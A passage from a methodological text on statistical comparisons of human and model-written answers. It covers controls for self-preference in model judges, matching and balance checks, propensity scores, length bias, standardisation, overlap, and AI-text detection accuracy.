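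### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A high harmful rate does not prove self-preference either. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, and would then vote for many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control that works as follows:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
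2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model that also answered the question wrongly.
4. Show the judge that model's wrong answer against the same correct answer, and record the probability that it votes for the wrong one.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

In symbols, if J is the judge, K the other model and R the reference, the difference for question x is:

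Δ(x) = P(J votes for J's wrong answer over R's) − P(J votes for K's wrong answer over R's)

If several other models were wrong, the researchers average over them. They then average Δ over all the questions and test whether the result is above zero. For tasks without an answer key, such as translation, they use other language models to judge which answer is worse.

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. About 34 of the 54 points therefore did not depend on whose answer it was. The same model's harmful rate of 86% is higher, probably because Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average of 30.6%, which was 5.1 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so its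 votes for itself were no sign of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, and 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. They write in the abstract that correcting the flaw "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%", but in the body of the paper 89.6% is the average share of the measured self-preference that the control accounts for.

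That average can mislead, because many judges show no remaining self-preference and a few show a lot. It doesn't mean that a typical judge keeps a tenth of its apparent self-preference. On the maths problems, the mean reduction was 98.8%, but seven of the 11 judges had reductions of more than 100% because they voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'. Those judges offset others such as Qwen2.5-72B, whose apparent self-preference fell by only 63%. On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points.

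### How alike the wrong answers are

The control matches answers only on whether they lost to the same reference answer, so two matched wrong answers can still differ in ways that affect a vote. A strong model may solve a problem correctly until a slip in the last line, while a weaker one goes wrong at the start. Any competent judge would find the first answer more convincing, so a strong model acting as judge could appear to favour its own wrong answers only because they are more convincing. This might partly explain why the larger models in the study tended to show more self-preference.

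Length could have a similar effect if the judge's own answers are longer and it gives longer answers higher scores. Familiarity is more difficult to handle because it may be how self-preference works. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. If self-preference does work this way, familiarity is a mediator, and researchers should match the wrong answers on plausibility but not on familiarity.

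Roytburg and colleagues checked their matching by applying stricter rules. They used only wrong answers that reached the same final answer as the judge's, then only those from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They also excluded models from the judge's own family. They report that the conclusions held, but the results for individual judges changed considerably. Qwen2.5-32B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 when the comparison used the two closest models. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5 when the final answers had to match. Four of the 11 judges switched between favouring and disfavouring themselves under at least one of the stricter rules, though some of those estimates were close to zero. None of these checks made the answers equal in length.

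The matching is weakest for tasks without a right answer. On summaries of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voted for their own losing summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' losing summaries. They may have been biased against their own writing, but an accurate judge would vote the same way if its own summaries lost badly and the other models' lost narrowly. GPT-5.2 decided which summaries lost but did not record by how much, so its verdicts can't rule this out.

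An outside judge could help settle such cases. If a third model also preferred Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers to other models' wrong answers by 20 points, those answers would probably just be more convincing. If it had no preference between them, self-preference would be the better explanation.

### One medical answer, eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, built a medical study around outside judges. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising clinicians had asked, and each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

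answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges favoured their own answers even without seeing the models' names, and showing the names reduced the average gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that test.

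Every judge ranks the same text, so differences in plausibility or length between two wrong answers can't produce this result, but differences in taste can. A model that writes briefly and values brevity will rank its own answers higher than judges who prefer detail would, even if it gives its own text no special treatment. The study also can't determine which judges were right, because the blinded review by physicians was incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol might be favouring itself, or it might value something in its answers that physicians would also value and the other judges missed.

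How biased a judge appeared depended on which of the simpler measures was used. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked those answers highly, at about second on average. Its rank bias was 0.97 places, which looks moderate but was almost the maximum, because an answer in second place can rise only one place. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of their competitors, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

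Scores can mislead because some judges are harsher than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Model and human judges also differ in harshness. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers in global health, the odds of a higher rating from GPT-5 than from human raters were about a third, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro they were almost six. A model judge that scores human answers lower than people do may be harsh on all answers, so researchers have to check whether it is equally harsh on model answers.

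Ansari and colleagues also examined length, and repeated the study with 200 simulated consultations in which each model played the doctor. Longer responses ranked higher in both tasks, by 1.31 places per doubling of length for written answers and by 1.66 to 3.00 places for consultations, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. This may be partly because longer responses gave more complete advice, but they also describe an earlier experiment in which some model judges gave high scores to long medical answers that belonged to unrelated questions.

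The relation between length and self-preference had opposite signs in the two tasks:

| Task | Change in answer rank bias when length doubles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | −0.54 places | −0.63 to −0.45 |
| Consultations, 2 turns | +0.30 | +0.17 to +0.43 |
| Consultations, 4 turns | +0.33 | +0.19 to +0.47 |
| Consultations, 6 turns | +0.29 | +0.16 to +0.41 |
| Consultations, 8 turns | +0.24 | +0.07 to +0.41 |

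The result on written answers may be due to all the judges ranking long answers highly, which leaves an answer's own model less room to move it up. But length improved ranks even more in the consultations, where self-preference grew. A correction for length estimated on one task could make self-preference look smaller on that task and larger on another. Researchers adjusting a model judge's verdicts for length would have to estimate the relation separately for each kind of text.

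## Matching and balance checks

A regression has to predict how judges would have compared answers of equal length. Matching avoids most of this prediction by comparing answers that are already alike. If a specialist and a model each write about 150 words on why glucose rises before breakfast, length can't explain why judges prefer one answer over the other.

### How to match human and model answers

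Suppose several specialists have answered each question in a set, and researchers have also run the model several times on each. Matching usually follows five steps, which Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, adapt to documents:

1. Choose the features on which the answers should be alike, such as length and the number of headings.
2. Choose a rule for how close two answers must be to count as a match.
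3. Pair human and model answers that satisfy the rule, and set the rest aside.
4. Check whether the matched groups are alike, and if they aren't, change the rule and try again.
5. Compare the judges' verdicts on the matched answers.

Both answers in a pair should respond to the same question, which holds topic and difficulty constant.

Researchers should choose the features to match on before they look at the verdicts, and keep the verdicts hidden until the last step. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, explain that a researcher who runs several versions of an analysis and reports the largest result will be wrong on average, even if each version would be right on average. (Roytburg and colleagues' control deliberately uses the verdicts by pairing answers that lost, but it tests a judge for self-preference and doesn't compare authors.) The choice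 of features also determines what the study measures. Matching on length, which is usually a mediator, removes part of the author's effect and can introduce bias.

The matching rule can make a large difference. Suppose the human answers to one question are 90, 120 and 195 words long, and the model's are 150, 205 and 260.

- **Exact matching** requires the same number of words, so it finds no pairs.
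- **Caliper matching** allows a fixed tolerance. With a caliper of 20 words, the human answer of 195 words matches the model's answer of 205.
- **Coarsened exact matching** sorts answers into bins and matches those in the same bin. With bins of 1–100, 101–200 and 201–300 words, the human answers of 120 and 195 words both match the model's answer of 150. The answers of 195 and 205 words don't match, although they are only 10 words apart.

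When matching on several features, researchers can set a caliper for each or combine the features into a single distance. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, accounts for how much each feature varies and how the features are correlated, so a gap of 100 words doesn't automatically outweigh a gap of three headings.

Researchers can also match on the propensity score, which here is the probability that an answer with given features came from the model. They usually estimate it by logistic regression. Suppose the result is:

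propensity score = σ(−3 + 0.01 × words + 0.5 × headings)

An answer with 300 words and no headings has a propensity score of σ(0), or 50%, and so does an answer with 100 words and four headings. The two would match perfectly even though they differ greatly in length and formatting.

### What matching offers over regression

Matching lets readers read each pair of answers and judge whether the two are similar enough to compare, which is much harder to do from a regression coefficient.

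Matching also makes the result depend less on the choice of formula. In the earlier example, where every human answer had 50 words and the model wrote 150 or 250, three reasonable formulas gave widely different estimates of the win rate at equal length. Matching with a caliper of 20 words would have found no pairs, which would have made clear that the data contained no comparison at equal length.

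King and Nielsen show that closer matches leave formulas less room to disagree. For two formulas that fit the data about equally well:

difference between their estimates ≤ (K₁ + K₂) × average distance to the nearest answer from the other side + h

K₁ and K₂ limit how steeply each formula's predictions can change with the features, and h is the most the formulas can disagree where data are plentiful. If the average distance is close to zero, the two estimates can differ by little more than h.

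Matching can be combined with regression. Imai, King and Stuart (2008) point out that matching only prepares the data, so researchers still need a way to estimate the effect. Researchers can compare averages if the matches are exact, or otherwise run a regression on the matched answers to adjust for the remaining differences. But adding the propensity score to a regression on all the answers doesn't have the same benefit. According to *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), groups that differ on the original features will also differ on the score, so the regression has to extrapolate just as far.

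The main drawback of matching is that it discards answers, which reduces precision and can change what the study measures. If only the longest tenth of the human answers have a match, the result applies to people who write at that length, and researchers should describe it that way.

### The standardised mean difference

A balance check usually starts with the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by a typical standard deviation (SD). Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, gives the formula as:

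d = (model average − human average) ÷ √((model SD² + human SD²) ÷ 2)

Suppose model answers average 210 words with an SD of 60, and human answers average 110 words with an SD of 80. The standardized mean difference, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled SD. The pooled SD is √((3,600 + 6,400) ÷ 2) = 70.7, so d = 100 ÷ 70.7 = 1.41. By a common rule of thumb, a feature is balanced if d is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the averages after matching on length are 160 and 155 words, d falls to 5 ÷ 70.7 = 0.07, using the same pooled SD.

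This calculation keeps the original denominator of 70.7. Matching tends to make each group more uniform, which lowers the SDs. If both had fallen to 25, dividing by the new figure would give 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20, and the matched answers would fail the check even though matching had removed 95% of the gap. Keith and colleagues instead divide by the SD of the treated group alone, which here would give 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67 before matching. A report should therefore include the formula as well as the result.

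Balance on one feature doesn't guarantee balance on another. Suppose the model's answers originally had an average of 4.0 headings (SD 3) and the human answers 0.5 (SD 1):

| Feature | Averages before matching (model, human) | d | Averages after matching on length (model, human) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 210, 110 | 1.41 | 160, 155 | 0.07 |
| Headings | 4.0, 0.5 | 1.57 | 3.5, 0.6 | 1.30 |

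Judges who like headings would still favour the model. The researchers could match on headings too, but they would find fewer pairs.

Averages can hide differences. A human group in which half the answers have 55 words and half have 255 would average 155, yet none of its answers would be close to that average. Researchers should compare the whole spread of each feature as well as its average.

Imai and colleagues argue that no level of imbalance is always safe, because bias also depends on how strongly the feature affects the outcome. In a simple linear case, the bias is the imbalance multiplied by that effect. If raising a feature by one SD changes approval by 40 points, an imbalance of 0.05 SD causes a bias of 2 points. If raising another feature by one SD changes approval by only 2 points, an imbalance of 0.5 SD causes a bias of 1 point. Under the 0.1 SD rule, the first feature would pass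 and the second would fail. Imai and colleagues recommend reducing imbalance as far as possible without losing too much data.

### Why significance tests are poor balance checks

Many researchers check balance with a significance test, and treat the groups as alike if the difference isn't significant. With two groups of n answers each, the usual test statistic is:

t = d × √(n ÷ 2)

Results are conventionally significant when t is above about 2. A difference of 0.2 SD gives t = 2.8 with 400 answers per group and t = 1.0 with 50, so the smaller study passes the balance check even though its groups are just as unbalanced. A very large study can fail the check over a much smaller difference, since 0.05 SD between groups of 10,000 gives t = 3.5.

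Matching makes this problem worse because it discards data. Imai and colleagues showed this with 428 students at a school that had introduced reforms and 434 at a comparison school. The two groups' earlier maths scores differed. Deleting comparison students at random left the gap in scores unchanged on average but lowered the t-statistic from 3.7 to 1.6. A researcher who kept trying stricter matching rules until the difference stopped being significant could wrongly conclude that the groups were balanced for the same reason.

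A significance test is also designed to draw conclusions about a wider population from a sample. The imbalance that biases a comparison is in the answers being compared, so researchers can measure it directly.

These tests can still reveal botched or manipulated assignment in randomised trials. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, a test could help show whether the uneven split in bachelor's degrees was suspicious, but not how much the split affected the results.

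### The dispute over propensity scores

King and Nielsen oppose matching on propensity scores, though they accept that the scores are useful for other purposes, such as weighting. They compare two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers assign each participant by coin toss. In the other, researchers first pair participants who are alike on every measured feature, then toss a coin within each pair. Both are unbiased, but only the second guarantees balance on the measured features. Matching directly on features can approach the second experiment, while matching on the propensity score can approach only the first, because answers with the same score can differ as much as the 300-word and 100-word answers above.

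They also describe a paradox in which stricter matching on the score can make balance worse. Once matching has removed the systematic differences between the groups, a tighter caliper discards answers more or less at random, and smaller groups tend to differ more by chance. In their simplest example, each group has one man and one woman. If researchers drop one person from each group at random, half the time they compare a man with a woman.

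King and Nielsen tested this with simulated data with a known true effect. They analysed each matched dataset with 512 regression formulas. As they tightened the caliper on the propensity score, the estimates at first became more alike and then spread apart. With the Mahalanobis distance, the estimates kept getting closer together. In data from two published studies, on civic education in Kenya and on cuts in foreign aid, tightening the caliper on the propensity score increased imbalance from the start.

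Wan replies that this is not a good reason to avoid propensity scores. If two answers have the same score, the remaining differences between them are due to chance and equally likely to go either way, so they average out over many pairs. If the model's answer is 100 words longer in one pair and 100 words shorter in another, the average difference is zero. King and Nielsen's measure ignores the direction of differences, so opposite differences can't cancel out. Wan also sees no reason to keep tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced, and cites research in which a caliper of 0.2 SD (on the log-odds of the score) removed over 90% of the bias from confounding. The bias in the simulation came from choosing the largest of the 512 estimates.

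A second reply, *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019), studies what happens when researchers can use each comparison unit only once. If model answers outnumber similar human answers, the good matches run out and some model answers are left with poor ones, even in a very large study. The propensity score is the coarsest summary that can still balance the features. Matching on anything finer, including the features themselves, would make this problem worse, so King and Nielsen's advice would not solve it.

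Part of the disagreement is about how researchers behave. Wan's defence works well for researchers who have many pairs and choose the analysis in advance. King and Nielsen worry about those who have one modest dataset and try several formulas. They reviewed 230 articles that applied the method to real data, and only 6% repeatedly checked balance and revised the score.

Matching directly on features seems better when there are only a few, such as length and headings. Pairing human and model answers to the same question already makes the comparison much like a paired experiment, so a propensity score adds less. King and Nielsen warn that the propensity score paradox also sets in sooner after exact matching on important features. The score becomes more useful with dozens of features, because direct matching may then find almost no pairs. Researchers who use it should check balance on each feature,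 because balance on the score alone isn't enough.

### Matching by length in AdapAlpaca

AdapAlpaca applies coarse bins to the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) replaced the leaderboard's single reference answer to each question with five written by GPT-4, in length ranges from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. If the tested model writes 340 words, the judge compares its answer with the reference answer in the 200–400 range. The researchers generate matches instead of looking for them among existing answers.

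Hu and colleagues divide the quality that judges perceive into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, and it tends to increase with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

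To test this division, the researchers changed one part while trying to hold the other constant. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row added length but no information, and the result won less than half the time against the original. Answers with biased, illogical or toxic content also lost, despite having similar information mass. When the researchers asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers won most often and concise ones least. This suggests that the judge favored information more than length itself. But entropy measures only the amount of information, so a high information mass doesn't prove that the extra words were useful to a reader.

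The researchers also collected human votes on GPT-4's answers under three different prompts. In the third, "Quality Enhancement", they asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt | Human votes, original reference | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, reference in same length range | GPT-4's votes, reference in same length range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
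| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

GPT-4's votes were within about one point of the human votes when the references were in the same length range. The length-controlled win rate, from the regression by Dubois and colleagues, differed from the human votes in the first column by 24, 7 and 17 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

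That was not a fair test of the regression, because the regression is supposed to remove the effect of length and the human votes in the first column include it. The human votes on answers of similar length are a better standard, and the regression was off from those by 6, 2 and 10 points. It still did worse than matching, but by much less.

The bins are also so wide that a 20-word answer and a 190-word reference fall in the same one, which may partly explain why concise answers still lost about 70% of the time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer fit a length bin can change its meaning or quality.

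They used the method to study direct preference optimisation, which trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training lengthened the average answer of the largest model tested from 184 words to 267. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the original reference and by 7.0 points against references of similar length, so most of the improvement didn't depend on length.

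All these comparisons were between models. To do the same with a human baseline, researchers would need people to answer each question at several lengths, which would cost more.

### Matching on what a text is about

Some differences between texts, such as subject, are harder to reduce to a few numbers than length or headings. Keith and colleagues describe how Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied whether the perceived gender of an article's author affects how often other scholars cite it. An article's subject may affect both, so Roberts and colleagues needed to compare articles on similar subjects. They summarised each article by its mix of topics, added an estimated propensity score, and matched articles that fell into the same coarse bins on these measures.

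Mozer and colleagues compared 130 ways of matching texts, including versions of this method, on 3,361 news articles from Fox News and CNN. They then asked people to rate how similar the paired articles were, from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about the same event).

One method divided each of ten topics into two bins and found 1,605 pairs, but their average quality was only 1.4. Another used 30 topics and three bins. Its average quality was higher, at 5.7, but it found only 50 pairs. The best results came from comparing the words directly by cosine similarity, which measures how similar the proportions of different words are in two texts. One version of this method found 582 pairs with an average quality of 7.1.

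Cosine similarity ignores length, since repeating a text leaves its word proportions unchanged. Matching on it could therefore pair a 100-word answer with a 300-word answer that uses the same vocabulary, so researchers who also want equal lengths would need a separate rule for length.

Text matching is most useful when people and models have answered different questions, as in a hospital's records of past messages. Mozer and colleagues matched patients partly on doctors' notes, because phrases such as "wheelchair bound" revealed frailty that was missing from the numerical records. The wording of a patient's question could similarly reveal how serious or complicated the problem is. The question is written before the answer, so matching on it can remove confounding without removing any of the effect of having a model rather than a person answer.

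Matching on the content of the answers is riskier. If the model usually warns patients when to seek urgent care and specialists usually don't, requiring similar content will discard many of the pairs that show this difference.

People can check text matches by reading them, which isn't possible with most other data. Mozer and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict people's ratings of text pairs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings of new pairs. That model learned from news articles, so it might not work for medical answers. Keith and colleagues caution against automatically adjusting for all of a text without human checks.

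### Direct standardisation

Researchers can also make groups comparable by reweighting them, which discards fewer texts than pairing does. Direct standardisation divides the texts into bins, calculates each group's average in each bin, and combines the averages using the same weights for both groups. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, used it to compare dependency length, which is how far apart grammatically linked words are in a sentence. Longer dependencies are harder to read, but long sentences tend to have longer dependencies whoever writes them. The researchers divided sentences into five bins, from 1–5 words to 21–30, and dropped any sentence longer than 30 words. They weighted each bin by its share of the dependencies in Wikipedia:

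standardised length = sum over the bins of (Wikipedia's share × the source's average in that bin)

Suppose dependencies average 2 words in length in short sentences and 4 in long ones, for both people and a model. If long sentences contain 75% of the model's dependencies but 25% of people's, the overall averages are 3.5 for the model and 2.5 for people. Weighting short and long sentences equally makes both averages 3.0, so the whole gap was due to sentence length.

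Clark and colleagues found that, even after standardisation, most of the nine leading models they tested used longer dependencies in conversation than people did. But the human baseline for conversation was film and television subtitles, and scripted dialogue differs from a chatbot's advice in other ways besides sentence length. Their essay comparison is better matched because the models and the students wrote on the same assignments. Dropping the longest sentences may also have removed some of the hardest to read.

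The choice of weights can change the result. Suppose a model leads people by 10 points on short answers and trails by 2 points on long ones. If 80% of people's answers are short, weighting by their mix gives the model a lead of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points. If only 20% of the model's answers are short, weighting by its mix gives a lead of 0.4 points. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the verdicts and report the result for each bin. They also need answers from both sides in every bin, because they can't calculate a difference where one side has none.

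## When human and model texts do not overlap

Matching and reweighting work only if some human and model answers resemble each other. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*: a text with any given set of features could have come from a human or the model, so its propensity score (the probability that the model wrote it) is above 0 and below 1. In practice, researchers often look for scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because at a score of 0.999 there is only one human text for every 999 from the model.

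Matching on more features can remove more confounds, but it can also leave fewer comparable texts. If researchers match a specialist's answers about glucose with a model's on length and headings alone, the pairs may still differ in tone, vocabulary or advice. They could instead match on a much richer description, such as an embedding, which is a list of hundreds of numbers that a language model uses to represent a passage. But it may be possible to tell from those numbers who wrote each answer, and then none of the specialist's answers has a comparable answer from the model.

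### Why extra features leave fewer pairs

Suppose 70% of model answers and 30% of human answers end with an offer of further help. If there are equal numbers of each, an answer with the offer has a propensity score of 0.7 and an answer without it has a score of 0.3, so every answer has possible matches. Now suppose researchers measure many features that are just as uneven and independent of one another:

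| Features measured | Lowest possible error in guessing the author | Answers with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 34% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Each feature alone is weak evidence that the model wrote an answer, but several together can be strong evidence. If an answer has eight of the ten features, the odds are 161 to 1 that it came from the model.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, point out that this conflicts with the usual advice to adjust for as much as possible. Every added variable makes a hidden confounder less likely and overlap harder to achieve. They also calculate how alike two groups must be for overlap to hold. For equal groups, uncorrelated features and scores that all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, their result works out as:

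average gap between the groups ≤ 2.67 standard deviations ÷ √(number of features)

With 100 features, the average gap can be at most 0.27 standard deviations, and with 1,000 at most 0.08, so the human and model texts would have to be nearly balanced before matching. The limit is looser when features are strongly correlated, as word count and sentence count are, because a second measure of the same thing adds little information about whether a human or a model wrote the text.

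### How well classifiers can tell the texts apart

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 simple features, such as sentence length and punctuation, in about 45,000 texts by people and eight open models. A logistic regression on these features correctly identified whether a person or a model wrote a text 91.7% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 99.1% across the eight open models, and was 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash. The clearest difference was in lexical diversity, which averaged two standard deviations higher in the models' texts.

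In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) used 66 mostly grammatical features to sort texts into students' reports, experts' articles and passages by four models. Their classifier was 99.46% accurate, and it confused human and model writing in only three of the 1,470 test texts. These results probably overstate how well the two can be told apart by authorship alone. The models continued published academic papers, while the students described a regression for a course, so the classifier could also have picked up on genre. Models also wrote 84% of the texts, so always guessing "model" would have been 84% accurate at telling human from model texts.

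Detectors that learn from the full text can outperform those that use a short list of features. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports token-level accuracy of up to 99.6% across 21 models.

Detection is less reliable in several situations. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites accuracies near 98% for GPT-4 but reports that performance falls on short texts and on texts that mix human and machine writing. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial detectors often classified text from base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, as human. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček had models continue human texts. Most models shifted the style in similar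 directions, but some reproduced it closely.

Further training on one author's work can make a model's imitations of that author much harder to detect. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the literary imitations that models wrote from prompts, but only 3% of those by a model trained on the author's complete works.

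A detector's failure to separate human and model texts does not prove that they overlap, because a better detector might succeed. Shan and colleagues also compared human texts that a model had edited with unedited ones. Using their 14 features, they ranked the edited text in a pair as more machine-like 80% of the time. A neural detector that read the full text did so 97% of the time. The texts therefore overlap considerably on the 14 features but much less when compared on their full text.

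Detector accuracy also drops substantially when the subject matter or the model changes, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) adds that even strong detectors can confidently label human text from a new field as machine-written. This weakness matters a great deal to a student accused of cheating, but it is little help to researchers looking for overlap, because they can train a classifier on texts from their own study.

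### From classifier error to comparable texts

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show how a classifier's accuracy limits the number of comparable texts. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the chosen features, and let a be a margin such as 0.1. Then:

share of texts with propensity scores between a and 1 − a ≤ R ÷ a

Even the best classifier, which always guesses the likelier author, has at least a 10% chance of being wrong about any text with a score between 0.1 and 0.9. If such texts make up a share S of the total, they add at least 0.1 × S to the overall error rate, R. S can therefore be at most R ÷ 0.1.

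With an error of 2%, at most 20% of the texts are comparable, and with an error of 0.5%, that limit falls to 5%. R is unknown, but it can't be higher than the true error rate of a real classifier, which researchers can estimate on texts the classifier has not seen. They should use equal numbers of human and model texts, since otherwise the error may be low only because nearly all the texts come from one source.

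The bound, which D'Amour and colleagues also derived, is only an upper limit on the share of comparable answers. In the example with ten features, an error of 9.9% gives a limit of 99%, though only 34% of the answers are comparable. The 21% error for GPT-5.4-mini gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative. A very accurate classifier therefore shows that overlap is poor, but we cannot tell from a mediocre one whether overlap is good or poor.

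Neubrander and colleagues developed the bound for studies of how a property of a text affects its readers, such as whether positive wording in a review makes people buy the product. They represent each review by a set of numbers and adjust for those. For this to give the right answer, they need four assumptions:

- **One version of the treatment.** "Positive wording" means the same thing in every review, and one reader's response doesn't depend on what other readers saw.
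- **No hidden confounding.** Among reviews with the same other attributes and the same representation, those with positive and negative wording would have sold equally well on average if their wording had been the same.
- **Sufficiency.** The representation keeps everything about those other attributes that matters for sales.
- **Overlap.** Whatever the representation, the review could have been positive or negative.

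A more detailed representation makes sufficiency more plausible and overlap less plausible, which is the trap in the paper's title.

### Masking a word list

Their remedy is to mask the words that define the treatment, removing them before computing the representation. Without "loved" and "hated", the reviews "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" differ only in the product. The representation can still record the type of product, which may affect both tone and sales, but it no longer records the sentiment directly. Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap still holds after masking if the confounders themselves overlap and the remaining words carry no further information about the treatment.

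Without masking, an average of 99.98% of the simulated documents had propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 1.7% with masking. Erasing every linear trace of the treatment from the representation also restored overlap, but it erased the confounders' traces too, and the estimates were no better than a raw comparison of averages.

Because language models need whole sentences, the researchers replaced the words with a placeholder during training instead of deleting them. The proof doesn't cover this version, because the placeholders can reveal the treatment. It still worked fairly well on real Amazon reviews with simulated sales, where typically 87% to 98% of the scores stayed within the range.

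Masking works for sentiment because a list of words can define it, but nobody could write such a list for authorship. Researchers could delete "as an AI" and every em dash, but they couldn't delete lexical diversity, which depends on the whole text. People and models also differ in ordinary grammar. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found clear differences between people and the old GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT using only 27 common words such as "the", "not" and "and". Deleting every word that people and models use at different rates would make the answers unreadable. It would also remove useful content, such as a warning to seek urgent care, if models include it more often.

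### When a lack of overlap is only apparent

Some failures of overlap come from how researchers represent the text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) gives a case in which a single hidden confounder has good overlap, but researchers represent it with many redundant text features. The features predict the treatment almost perfectly, even though the confounder doesn't.

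Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way round the problem. A text always reveals whether it is polite, so adjusting for the whole text leaves no overlap between polite and rude emails. But researchers don't need the words that only convey politeness. They need the parts of the text that could confound the comparison, such as the topic. The method has four steps:

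1. Train a language model to make two predictions from each text, one of the outcome if the text has the treatment and one if it does not.
2. Set the text aside and keep only the two predictions.
3. Estimate each text's propensity score from those two numbers.
4. Combine the predictions and the scores in an estimator that can tolerate moderate errors in both.

Two emails can use completely different words and still be comparable if the model makes the same pair of predictions for both. Comparing such emails estimates a form of controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the treatment while the rest of the text's content stays fixed.

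The method assumes that the text contains all the common causes of treatment and outcome, and that it divides into a part shaped only by the treatment, a part shaped only by other attributes and a part shaped by both. It also assumes that nobody could tell for certain which treatment a text had from the last two parts alone, and that readers always perceive the treatment the writer intended.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products with simulated outcomes. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, depending on the setting, but the intervals from a simpler method that used only the predicted outcomes almost never contained it. When Neubrander and colleagues applied Gui and Veitch's method to their own Amazon data, typically only 2% to 6% of reviews had scores between 0.1 and 0.9. They were testing a competitor to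 masking, but their result suggests that the overlap problem can persist even after a text is reduced to two predictions.

The method is poorly suited to studying authorship. If readers always perceive the treatment, which here is authorship, then judges always recognise the model's writing and the test is not blind. The direct effect is also an odd quantity to estimate here, because blind judges see only the text, and matching on all of it would guarantee a tie.

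The idea behind the method is still useful because it helps researchers focus on what confounds the comparison, such as the difficulty of the questions. If the humans and the model both answer every question, the questions overlap completely, no matter how different the answers look. Researchers need the answers to overlap only if they want to hold some feature of the answers constant, such as length.

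### What trimming leaves behind

Researchers who need overlap often trim their data, dropping every text with a propensity score outside a chosen range. D'Amour and colleagues note that this changes the estimand unless the effect is the same for all texts.

In the example with ten features, the average model answer has seven and the average human answer has three. Trimming to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps only answers with four, five or six features. The remaining model answers have 5.5 features on average and the remaining human answers have 4.5, so the comparison is between unusually human-like model answers and unusually model-like human answers.

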